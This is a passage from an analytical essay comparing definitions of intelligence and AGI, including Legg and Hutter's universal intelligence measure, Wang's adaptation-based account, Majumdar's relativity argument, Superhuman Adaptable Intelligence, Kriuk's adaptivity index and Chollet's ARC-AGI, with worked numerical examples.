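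That criterion is entirely about performance. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and accept that an impossibly large look-up table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well enough. The formula also gives a number rather than a class, so a taxonomy would need added cut-offs. Still, it is the most ambitious definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on a particular test. The difficulty is that its scores depend on which computer is chosen as the reference.

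### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only three environments. The first rewards the agent for always pressing the same button, the second rewards it for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. One agent, a simple learner, learns both button games after a few mistakes but never wins at chess. The other, a chess engine, always wins at chess but can't play the button games. The program lengths in this example are unrealistically short, to keep the arithmetic simple.

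| Environment | Learner's reward | Engine's reward | Program length and weight on machine A | Program length and weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 0.8 | 0 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Alternating buttons | 0.8 | 0 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 2 bits, 1/4 |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.8 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.3 and the engine scores 1/64, or about 0.016. Machine B has the rules of chess built in, which uses up some of its shortest codes, so the button games need longer programs. On this machine the learner scores 0.8 × (1/32 + 1/64) = 0.0375 and the engine scores 0.25. Switching machines reverses the ranking, even though neither agent has changed.

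Kolmogorov complexity has some protection against this. Machine B can run any program for machine A using a translator, so switching from A to B adds at most the length of the translator to any K. If the shortest program for a file has a million bits, a 100-bit translator makes no practical difference. But the weights in Υ are powers of 2, so 100 extra bits can divide an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. A fixed number of extra bits matters most for the environments with the shortest programs, which also have the greatest influence on the sum.

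Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose among simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be in the worst case and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

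Their construction uses an agent that never does anything and an environment where doing nothing on the first move leads to maximum reward forever, while any other first move leads to zero reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the idle agent scores above 0.999 out of 1, and every agent that starts by doing something scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. A similar environment can give zero reward for whatever AIXI does first. In general, for any agent that a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

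These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main results unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt rated machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but the choice of standard is then open to the same dispute. This rule might not even exclude the rigged machine, because the environment that favours the idle agent is simple to describe, and cutting the weights of all other environments to a thousandth is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to each of their programs.

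Agents also can't be ranked across all computable environments unless someone decides which environments matter more. Without such weights, agent X would count as more intelligent than agent Y only if X did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens, because wherever X and Y first act differently, some environment rewards Y's choice forever and punishes X's.

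### No free lunch

Giving equal weight to every task in a finite set, which might look like the neutral choice, can make all algorithms perform equally well on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, for classification, where a learner sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. The theorem assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely, and it counts errors only on items whose labels the learner hasn't seen. Under these assumptions, every algorithm has an average error rate of 50% with two possible labels and 90% with ten.

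For example, suppose that the sky on each of three days is either blue or green. There are eight possible sequences. If the first two days are blue, only two sequences remain, one in which the third day is blue and one in which it is green. These are equally likely by assumption, so no method of prediction can beat a coin toss. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the same would be true after 1,000 years of blue skies.

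Some critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. This is a good reply, because a world in which all labellings are equally likely is almost pure noise. Fewer than one string of bits in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, since there are too few short programs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the real world contains and how well a learner's assumptions suit them.

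If simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, the past is evidence about the future. Three blue days have a simpler description than two blue days and a green one, so after two blue days the learner should bet on blue. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under such a weighting some algorithm does better than chance, although they call this result extremely weak. Their stronger results require structured problems and well-chosen training examples.

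Weighting environments by simplicity requires defending both the preference for simplicity and a particular measure of it. Program length depends on the machine. On one with a built-in command for "blue until tomorrow, then green", the program for that sequence could be shorter than the program for "always blue". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that Legg and Hutter use to justify their weights.

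Simple environments also differ from the one we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth can do better here than AIXI, Hutter's universal agent. A self-driving car built by Google would be much safer than one driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving. Most people who want to know how intelligent a machine is care a lot about how well it does on Earth.

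### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the choice of weights part of the definition of AGI. On this account nothing is simply AGI. An agent can be AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution μ that fixes how likely each task is to come up, a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as computing time. Relative to those choices, the agent has to satisfy nine axioms:

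| Axiom | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set score on all but a small share of tasks |
| Adaptivity | Reach a set score after limited practice within a task |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after practising on others |
| Compositionality | Usually manage a combination of two tasks if it can do each, without an explosion in resources |
| Robustness | Rarely lose more than a set amount when a task changes in permitted ways |
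| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each one |
| Tool use | Score higher on average with tools than without them |
| Calibration | State levels of confidence that match its rate of success |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the rules, and succeed while keeping them |

All nine axioms involve performance. Strangely, the transfer and tool-use axioms imply that an agent with a perfect score on every task without tools or practice isn't AGI, because tools and practice can't improve its score. The axioms are a reasonable list of things people associate with general intelligence, but they need repair to serve as necessary conditions.

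Majumdar's first main theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. Suppose breadth requires success on 90% of tasks, and an agent succeeds on 98% of programming tasks and 60% of negotiations. If programming makes up 80% of the distribution and negotiation the rest, the agent succeeds on 90.4% of tasks and passes. If the two are equally common, it succeeds on 79% and fails. A guarantee that covers every possible distribution doesn't solve the problem, because one possible distribution consists entirely of the agent's worst task, so the guarantee can be no better than the agent's score on that task.

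The theorem on fragility concerns small changes in μ. If an agent may fail on 5% of tasks and currently fails on 2%, moving a little over 3% of the distribution onto tasks it can't do disqualifies it. Majumdar describes the necessary shifts as arbitrarily small, which is too strong. The proof uses shifts larger than the permitted failure rate, and an agent with some margin can still qualify after smaller ones. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar flaw. It treats any harmful change as a violation, even when the harm affects fewer tasks than the axiom allows.

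A further theorem limits the gap between an agent's average score on n practice tasks and its true average under μ. If I is the information the trained agent carries about those tasks (in nats, about 1.44 bits each), the expected gap is at most √(2I/n). With 200 tasks and one nat, the limit is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When I is small, the agent has memorised little about its practice tasks and should do about as well on new ones from the same distribution. This counts against Majumdar's conclusion that observed gains are poor evidence of broad transfer when I is small, although the agent may still fail under a different distribution.

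The last major result is that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it satisfies the axioms. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can answer any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. But Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, a certifier could in principle run the agent on every task and work out the answer, even if that took far too long in practice. The result may hold for some infinite families of tasks, but it would need a different proof, and engineers could still certify one particular agent. It therefore gives only weak support to Majumdar's claim that plans for self-improving AI are ill-posed if the AI has to certify its own generality.

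The relativity result is much more secure than the undecidability result, but less surprising. Majumdar defines AGI by success over a distribution, so whether a system qualifies depends on the distribution. The result still matters because popular definitions don't specify one. "Matches people across most cognitive tasks" has no definite meaning without a rule for counting tasks. Writing emails could be one task or fifty, and "most" could refer to kinds of task, hours of work or economic value. Two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they count differently.

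A distribution of tasks can be specified without a benchmark, for example as "paid office work in 2026, weighted by hours". Legg and Hutter's definition also meets Majumdar's demand for a specified distribution, since the reference machine determines the weights. The argument doesn't apply to classes defined independently of performance, such as programs that search ahead through possible moves.

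### Turning the definition into a test

One way to estimate Υ is to sample environments at random. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and used each as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so this method favours simple environments without requiring K to be computed. Because some programs might never stop, Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran each environment a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

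In long trials the agents ranked in the expected order. A program that approximates AIXI came first, followed by several versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method. A simple agent that ignored its observations did worse, though still better than random. Small changes to the reference machine left the results much the same. This is some evidence that ordinary machines don't behave like Leike and Hutter's rigged ones, but it comes from variants of a single machine. Legg and Veness describe the dependence on the machine as perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. They note that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists.

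In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) aimed to design a test that could measure the intelligence of any biological or artificial system, existing or future. Conventional IQ tests were unsuitable because a small program written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003 had scored fairly well on many of them. Their "anytime" test would give a rough result if the examiner stopped it early and a more accurate one if it ran for longer.

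*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains how the test departs from Legg and Hutter's measure. The test uses only environments that can distinguish between agents. It starts with very simple ones, then adjusts their complexity and speed to how well the agent is doing. The result reflects how far the agent gets, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted average over all environments. Each kind of subject gets the same tasks through a suitable interface, so a person might see symbols on a screen while a program receives numbers.

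The researchers built a prototype and gave it to people and to simple learning programs. Its environments had only three, six or nine states, with rewards and punishments that moved through them in a fixed pattern. People did no better than basic Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list other possible explanations: the prototype didn't adapt to the subject as the full test would, its patterns weren't very complex, and it included no social behaviour. They concluded that it "does not measure intelligence properly". Neither this test nor the BF test became a standard way to compare AI systems.

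Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2007 that the human brain is quite specialised for information from human senses, so people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. If so, the prototype's result could have been roughly right. Rejecting it requires a reason, independent of the score, to think people are more intelligent than a table of past rewards. The obvious candidate is everything else that people can learn to do.

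## Intelligence defined as the ability to adapt

A person who did no better than basic Q-learning on that prototype test could still learn Portuguese, bookkeeping or the cello, while the program could only keep filling in its table of rewards. The psychologist Jean Piaget called intelligence the most highly developed form of mental adaptation, and several AI researchers have built definitions on the same idea. These definitions sort systems by how they change with experience, which looks like a promising way to classify them without measuring performance.

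### Five ways to resemble a human mind

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang observes that every definition of AI names some way in which a computer should resemble a person. Wang describes both the computer and the person by their sequences of perceptions, internal states and actions. The definitions differ over which parts of these sequences have to match.

| Definition by | What the computer has to share with people | Main difficulty |
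|---|---|---|
| Structure | Internal states like those of a brain, as well as perceptions and actions | Rules out minds built in any other way |
| Behaviour | Similar actions in response to similar perceptions | Human behaviour also depends on human bodies, history and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to certain problems | No good rule for choosing the problems |
| Function | Separate abilities such as reasoning, planning and vision | Researchers develop the parts separately and can't easily join them |
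| Principle | A general rule that links a lifetime of experience to a lifetime of actions | The mind may be too messy for one rule |

A faithful simulation of a brain would satisfy the structural definition. Wang compares pursuing this kind of intelligence to wanting a machine to fly as a bird does, which is a different goal from wanting it to fly. The best-known behavioural definition comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing offered the game only as a sufficient condition, because a machine might think in a way unlike ours and fail it.

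Benchmarks fit the definition of intelligence as capability, the ability to solve problems. If every problem counts, that definition makes a payroll program AI, but if only problems that require a human mind count, each one stops counting as soon as a program solves it. Wang adds that people usually don't consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem, even when the solution is perfect.

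Wang disagrees with the many researchers who hope that these approaches will eventually converge, or that each describes part of the same phenomenon. He argues that a machine built to resemble the brain and a machine built to solve hard problems need different designs, and that progress on one may not help the other.

Wang classifies Hutter's work on ideal agents as defining intelligence by principle, but universal intelligence is defined by performance. Whether a definition based on a principle avoids performance therefore depends on the principle.

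### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Three conditions make them insufficient. The system is finite, with limited speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer can come too late to be useful. It is also open, so people can tell it or ask it anything in a form it can take in. A doctor on a night shift works under all three conditions, but a program that sorts a list doesn't, because its programmer has already found a procedure that always works and the computer has time to run it.

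AIXI doesn't meet these conditions either, since it has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter thought it unnecessary or wrong to include resource limits in a definition of intelligence. Wang's definition requires them, because a system with enough knowledge and time would not need to adapt.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system predicts what will happen from its past experience and adjusts its behaviour to suit, within its own lifetime. Evolution doesn't count, because it changes a species and not an individual. Wang also stresses that adaptation is "the attempt, not the consequence". Suppose a shopkeeper orders extra umbrellas after three wet weeks, and then a drought begins. The shop would have earned more without the order, but the order was still adaptive because it was a sensible response to the shopkeeper's experience at the time.

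Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt, so the definition doesn't have to name any problem that an intelligent system must solve. Wang treats a fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence. Under this definition, a sorting program has no intelligence even if it is right every time. A learner may have plenty and still keep failing in a chaotic environment. Wang accepts that a fixed program is often the better tool, because it is simpler and more efficient when conditions hardly change. Neither kind of system does well when conditions change too wildly.

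Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* applies the idea to animals and aliens. People who study animal behaviour already separate instinct, which a species inherits, from intelligence, which depends on what an individual has learned. The distinction doesn't depend on how complex the behaviour is, since a spider can spin an intricate web by instinct. If explorers met a creature from another planet, they would have no reason to expect it to pass for human or to be good at what we are good at. They would do better to check whether it could adapt to surroundings new to it.

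Wang's definition still depends a little on success. Wang judges whether an adjustment is adaptive by the system's past experience, which seems hard to do without asking whether the adjustment would have worked if the past had continued. For example, a shopkeeper who orders sun cream after three wet weeks has changed because of experience, but the change isn't adaptive because it would fail if the rain continued. Wang also expects an open system to handle unfamiliar tasks "reasonably", which must at least exclude a system that accepts every request and then ignores it. But neither requirement sets a level of skill, so Wang's class is very close to fully performance-independent.

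Wang also holds that intelligence comes in degrees, which are much harder to define without measuring performance. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) uses S(t) for a system's problem-solving score at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that score is rising. In ordinary computation, S(t) is constant and S′(t) is zero. In most machine learning, the score rises during training and then levels off. In an adaptive system, such as Wang's own reasoning program NARS, S(t) has no fixed ceiling and S′(t) stays roughly constant. Wang calls S(t) skill and considers S′(t) closer to what people mean by intelligence.

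IQ tests can use skill to measure intelligence because people start life with similar abilities, so whoever can do more at a given age has probably learned faster. Programs have no common starting point. One may score highly because it learned quickly or because somebody wrote the answers into it, and nobody can tell which from the final score.

S′(t) measures the results of adaptation, not the attempt, so the shopkeeper with the unsold umbrellas has a negative S′(t). In Wang's scheme, then, a system can belong to the class without succeeding at anything, but its rank within the class depends on how fast its success grows. A score out of 100 also can't rise at a constant rate forever, so the measure needs an unlimited scale or an endless supply of harder tasks.

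### The artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's idea but defines intelligence in a way that relies much more on success. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and more. AGI is then a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist would have to set priorities, plan useful experiments and carry them out. Bennett thinks this takes motives, autonomy, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between gathering knowledge and acting on it.

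The scientist is a good model for adaptation, because much of the job is finding out things nobody could have taught. Bennett's rule for comparing systems is less useful, because it leaves most pairs unranked. If one system can run a chemistry laboratory and another can run a farm, neither completes all of the other's tasks, so the rule ranks neither as more adaptable. The rule also compares systems by the tasks they complete, so it is a performance criterion even though it doesn't specify a benchmark.

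Bennett's more original point is that people should classify more than the software. Success also depends on the body or hardware that turns software into behaviour, and on the environment, which includes the people who judge the result. Bennett writes this as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, and argues that claims about the whole expression are pointless if they are based on f₁ alone. For example, a better gripper can let a robot succeed at a task it used to fail, with no change to its program. Bennett calls ignoring this dependence "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and blames it for Legg and Hutter's trouble with reference machines.

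### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of today's language models. The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't.

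Goldfeder and colleagues arrive at this by mapping existing definitions on two axes. One axis separates systems that can *do* tasks out of the box from systems that can *learn* to do them. The other is the scope of those tasks, which can be anything, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. The definitions form three clusters. "Adaptive Generalists" emphasise efficient learning in open environments, "Cognitive Mirrors" reproducing the range of human thought, and "Economic Engines" useful or valuable work. SAI combines learning with the scope "anything important". Goldfeder and colleagues also consider a third axis, from observable ability to subjective experience, but leave it out because they know of no test for it that could guide engineers.

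They argue that a good definition must meet three criteria. It must be feasible, so that somebody could in principle build what it describes. It must be internally consistent, so that a definition of "general" intelligence describes something general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They then criticize definitions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, Legg and Hutter, the AI researcher François Chollet, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks.

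| Source | Definition in brief | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's group | Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis | Does pretty much any cognitive task people can do | Inconsistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet | Acquires skills efficiently, with human-like general intelligence as the goal | Inconsistent | Chollet grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
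| Google DeepMind | Performs a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible | Finite resources can't support direct performance on so much |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | The range includes everything computable |
| OpenAI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent, and also unassessable | Covers only part of all tasks, and would need an ever-growing set of tests |

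Goldfeder and colleagues give OpenAI's definition two verdicts because they list it twice, once crediting it to the Google DeepMind paper. They say that some definitions fail in several ways and that they highlight only one failure each time, so the two verdicts don't conflict.

The verdict of inconsistency is mostly an objection to a name. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, and one of their two objections to his definition is the word "general". If OpenAI called its goal "artificial economic intelligence", the inconsistency would disappear without any change to the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names matter when they set the direction of a whole field, and that believing people to be general has led researchers to imitate people. That may be true, but it concerns a definition's influence rather than whether the definition identifies a clear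 class.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for infeasibility on the no-free-lunch theorem and on an argument about energy, that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This follows only if every task needs its own share, but one procedure for addition solves infinitely many sums. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but warn that it can also make a system worse at some of them. They therefore doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it contains specialised parts of its own. That is a large exception, because a single system with a protein module and a laundry module would be a specialist or a generalist depending on where an observer draws its boundary.

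SAI has trouble with the same criteria. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, and they think learning-based definitions have a clear advantage because nobody could test a system on everything it can do. But nobody could test how fast it learns everything, either, and if a fair sample of tasks is enough to estimate learning speed, it should also be enough to estimate existing abilities. They also leave "utility" undefined, so two people who disagree about which tasks are useful may disagree about whether a system is SAI. And although the measure is speed, the definition sets no time limit, so a system that needed a century to learn a skill could qualify.

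SAI is benchmark-independent, since it names no test. It is not performance-independent, because a member has to end up better than people.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues think that people make two mistakes about human generality. First, we are impressed by how much an educated person can do, from planning a trip to walking over rough ground. We mistake these tasks for all possible tasks because evolution shaped us to find them easy and they are useful to us. Second, we think that people can specialise in any task. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but a program that plays far better isn't particularly difficult to write. On this view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only compared with other humans.

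LeCun made a similar argument in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem constrains any finite system in practice. *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash* reports that he also compared the brain to a Turing machine. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun answered that he objected largely to the use of "general" to mean "human-level".

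Goldfeder and colleagues respond that they aren't confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis's general intelligence seems to mean adapting to any computable task with enough time and resources. They say that people have neither kind of intelligence, and feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

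It is true that a brain can learn only a sliver of all possible rules. Consider a rule that answers yes or no to every string of 100 bits. An arbitrary rule needs a table with 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, which is far more than any brain or computer could store. If generality means being able to learn arbitrary rules, no system is general, and the word can't be used to distinguish between systems. Almost all of those rules are also patternless noise, so being unable to learn them is only a minor limitation.

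The chess example is weaker because it is about skill, not breadth. Carlsen plays worse than a program but certainly plays chess, and most people can learn to play it badly. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), critics of LeCun make the related point that people are generalists compared with something like a calculator. This is a sensible way to use the word. It makes generality a comparison over some range of tasks, as Majumdar's relativity argument would suggest, and on that reading Hassabis and LeCun can both be right.

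### Counting the settings that people choose

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, keeps general intelligence as a distant goal and puts a stage before it, called Artificial Adaptive Intelligence (AAI). A system shows AAI to the extent that it needs no hyperparameters from people and still performs competitively over a diverse range of tasks. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that somebody chooses and the system doesn't learn, such as the size of the steps in which a neural network adjusts its weights. Kriuk says that no existing system fully achieves AAI.

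Kriuk calls a system narrow if a person has to adjust it whenever circumstances change, whereas most people call a system narrow if it can do only a few things. A language model that writes poetry and debugs software is still mostly narrow by Kriuk's definition, because people write its prompts, choose its documents and retrain it. Like the SAE levels, this definition classifies systems by whether a person or the system does a job, in this case adaptation. An agent that writes its own instructions and chooses its own documents would be less narrow, even if it used the same model.

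Kriuk grades systems by how much they adjust themselves. People choose every setting in level 0 systems. Level 1 systems choose values within a fixed structure, level 2 systems also choose their structure, and level 3 systems also adjust how they learn during training. Level 4 systems would also have abilities that Kriuk reserves for AGI, such as forming their own goals.

Kriuk also proposes a number, the adaptivity index:

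α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings people must choose for a new task, h_max is the number for a system that experts tune by hand for that task, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned system's. Later in the book, Kriuk restates the index as a weighted average of how far the system determines each of its own settings, and this version does not include ρ.

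Suppose the hand-tuned system has 50 settings. System X has the same 50, sets 45 itself, and performs 90% as well. System Y sets all 50 itself and performs 70% as well. On the first index, X scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and Y scores 0.70. On the second, if all settings have equal weight, X scores 0.9 and Y scores 1.0. Which system is more adaptive therefore depends on whether performance counts.

Neither version works well as a criterion. The first gives a pocket calculator full marks on arithmetic tasks, because a calculator has no settings for anyone to choose and gets everything right. The second rewards a system for choosing its own settings badly. Kriuk's longer definition requires a system to reconfigure itself after inferring something about the task, which would exclude the calculator. It also requires performance close to a specialist's, so it doesn't define AAI purely by who does the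 adapting. Kriuk's reason is that a system that needs no tuning because it does everything poorly isn't interesting.

### Looking inside and setting tests

None of these proposals settles how an evaluator could classify a system as a general adaptive intelligence. The term has no agreed definition, but if it covers systems that can learn a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, the evaluator could examine the system's internal workings or give it something to learn.

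The first step in inspecting a system is to check whether its weights or memory change after deployment, which an engineer with access can do quickly and without giving it any tasks. If nothing ever changes, the system isn't adapting. But change alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because a web server also changes when it adds a line to its log. The engineer would also have to trace how experience causes the changes and how they affect later behaviour.

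Wang uses inspection to compare versions of NARS. Other things being equal, a version is more intelligent if it can express more in its internal language, has more rules of inference, or has more ways to sense and act. This works because the versions have nearly everything else in common, but it doesn't help compare NARS with a neural network that has no list of inference rules. Inspection can't easily establish breadth either, because an update rule that looks completely general may learn hardly anything.

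A test can establish breadth, at least over a sample of tasks. The evaluator picks tasks the system hasn't seen, sets a standard, and counts how many trials the system needs to reach it. The evaluator also needs the system's starting score. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without any prior training. Such a system might pass on its first attempt, but so would one that already had the skill, so the number of trials can't distinguish them. Prior knowledge can also speed up learning without producing an immediate pass, as when a Spanish speaker learns Italian. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles partly to address this problem.

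### Two learning curves

Suppose that two systems, Sprinter and Stayer, start at 0% on an unfamiliar task. Sprinter can never get beyond 80%, but every five trials it closes half of the remaining distance to that ceiling. Stayer can approach 100%, but needs ten trials to close half of the remaining distance. After n trials their scores are

Sprinter: 80 × (1 − 2^(−n/5))

Stayer: 100 × (1 − 2^(−n/10))

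| Standard | Trials Sprinter needs | Trials Stayer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 8 |
| 60% | 10 | 14 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 |
| 78% | 27 | 22 |
| 90% | Never reaches it | 34 |

Sprinter learns faster if the standard is 60%, and Stayer learns faster if it is 78%, so which system adapts faster depends on the standard chosen.

Wang's S′(t) needs no pass mark, but it has a similar problem. At the start, Sprinter gains about 11 points per trial and Stayer about 7. After the seventh trial Stayer gains faster, so the ranking depends on when the evaluator measures the rate. The rate also depends on the scale of the scores. If a test uses an ordinal scale, which only ranks performances, the size and speed of a gain have no meaning. A count of trials is safer here, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change when a system passes a given point.

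The example supports the objection that speed of adaptation is itself a performance score. An evaluator needs tasks, a scoring rule and usually a standard to calculate it, and these make up most of a benchmark. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that a definition based on learning has a clear built-in metric.

The speed of adaptation and the level of skill are different quantities, even though an evaluator measures both by scoring tasks. A third system that scored 95% from the first trial and never changed would always beat Sprinter and would stay ahead of Stayer for more than 40 trials, but it would show no sign of learning.

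Whether performance is only evidence that a system belongs to a class depends on the class. For systems changed by experience, in Wang's sense, performance curves are evidence of a mechanism, and a system could belong even if its performance declined. General adaptive intelligence requires improvement, because learning a task means becoming able to do it. A system that constantly revised itself without getting better at anything would not belong. The definition needn't specify a benchmark or consider how much a system knows at the start, but it must include some criterion of success.

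### Learning within a prompt

It is harder to decide what counts as a change in a language model. Suppose someone invents a card game and explains it to a model in a prompt. The model plays badly at first, gets comments on its mistakes, and plays well by the twentieth hand. Its weights have not changed, and in a new conversation it would have no information about the game.

In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) treat adaptability as one of four conditions of agency, and say large models are adaptable because they refine their outputs through user feedback and continuous training. These processes are very different, because the effect of feedback may last only as long as the conversation, whereas further training, which developers arrange, changes the model's weights.

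Kriuk counts learning within a prompt as a system reconfiguring itself, but only to the extent that the model does the adapting. If an engineer spends a week finding the wording that makes the model play well, the engineer did most of the adapting. Wang's account of computation suggests a stricter answer. On this account, a computation returns to the same initial state after every run, so it always treats the same input the same way. A model that starts each conversation afresh fits this description quite well.

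Fixed weights alone can't disqualify a language model from being adaptive. NARS also has built-in rules that are mostly independent of its experience, and it stores what it learns in memory. A language model's weights can function like those rules, with the text of the conversation as its memory. Anyone who counts NARS as adaptive because its memory changes should accept that a model can adapt during a conversation, at least temporarily.

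A model that improves after seeing examples may be learning, or it may only be recognising a task it can already do. Three examples of French translation in a prompt, for instance, may only indicate which existing skill to use. An invented game is a better test, particularly if the evaluator gives one copy of the model accurate comments on its play and a second copy comments that don't match its play. If both copies improve equally, neither learned from the comments. If only the copy with accurate comments improves, it has used its experience to do something it couldn't do before.

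Most agents also have a harness around the model that can save notes. If the agent writes down what it learned about the game on Tuesday and reads the notes on Wednesday, it starts ahead even though its weights haven't changed. Without the notes, the model forgets what it learned, so an evaluator has to specify whether the system being classified is the model alone or the model with its notes. This is Bennett's point about judging software apart from its body. Here too, an engineer can inspect the system to check how much the notes can hold, whether the agent can revise them, and whether anything it learns survives once they are full.

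## ARC-AGI: a test of how efficiently a system learns

A fair test of learning has to account for what a system already knew. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on this principle in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and published a set of puzzles with it. Those puzzles became ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks meant to measure learning instead of accumulated skill. During 2026, the best score on the newest version rose from under 1% to 100%, and people still disagree about how much of the improvement came from the AI models themselves.

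### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any one task, either by writing the solution into the program or by training it on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new. A Go program that has played millions of games may beat every living player, but its record is poor evidence of how it would do at a newly invented game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, so of two systems that reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

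In simplified form,

Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × GD / (P + E)]

The other three terms all refer to the shortest program that does the task at the required level.

- P, for *priors*, is the share of that program that the system already had at the start.
- E, for *experience*, is the useful information the system receives while learning, relative to the length of the program. Information it has already absorbed doesn't count. A lesson it failed to absorb counts again when someone repeats it, so E can be greater than 1.
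- GD, for *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the program that the system can't get from its priors or from the simplest rule that fits its training examples. It is close to zero if the test is much like the training.

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could produce the skill. Suppose three systems learn a card game equally well, and that this level of skill is worth 1. With invented numbers, their scores might be:

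| System | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
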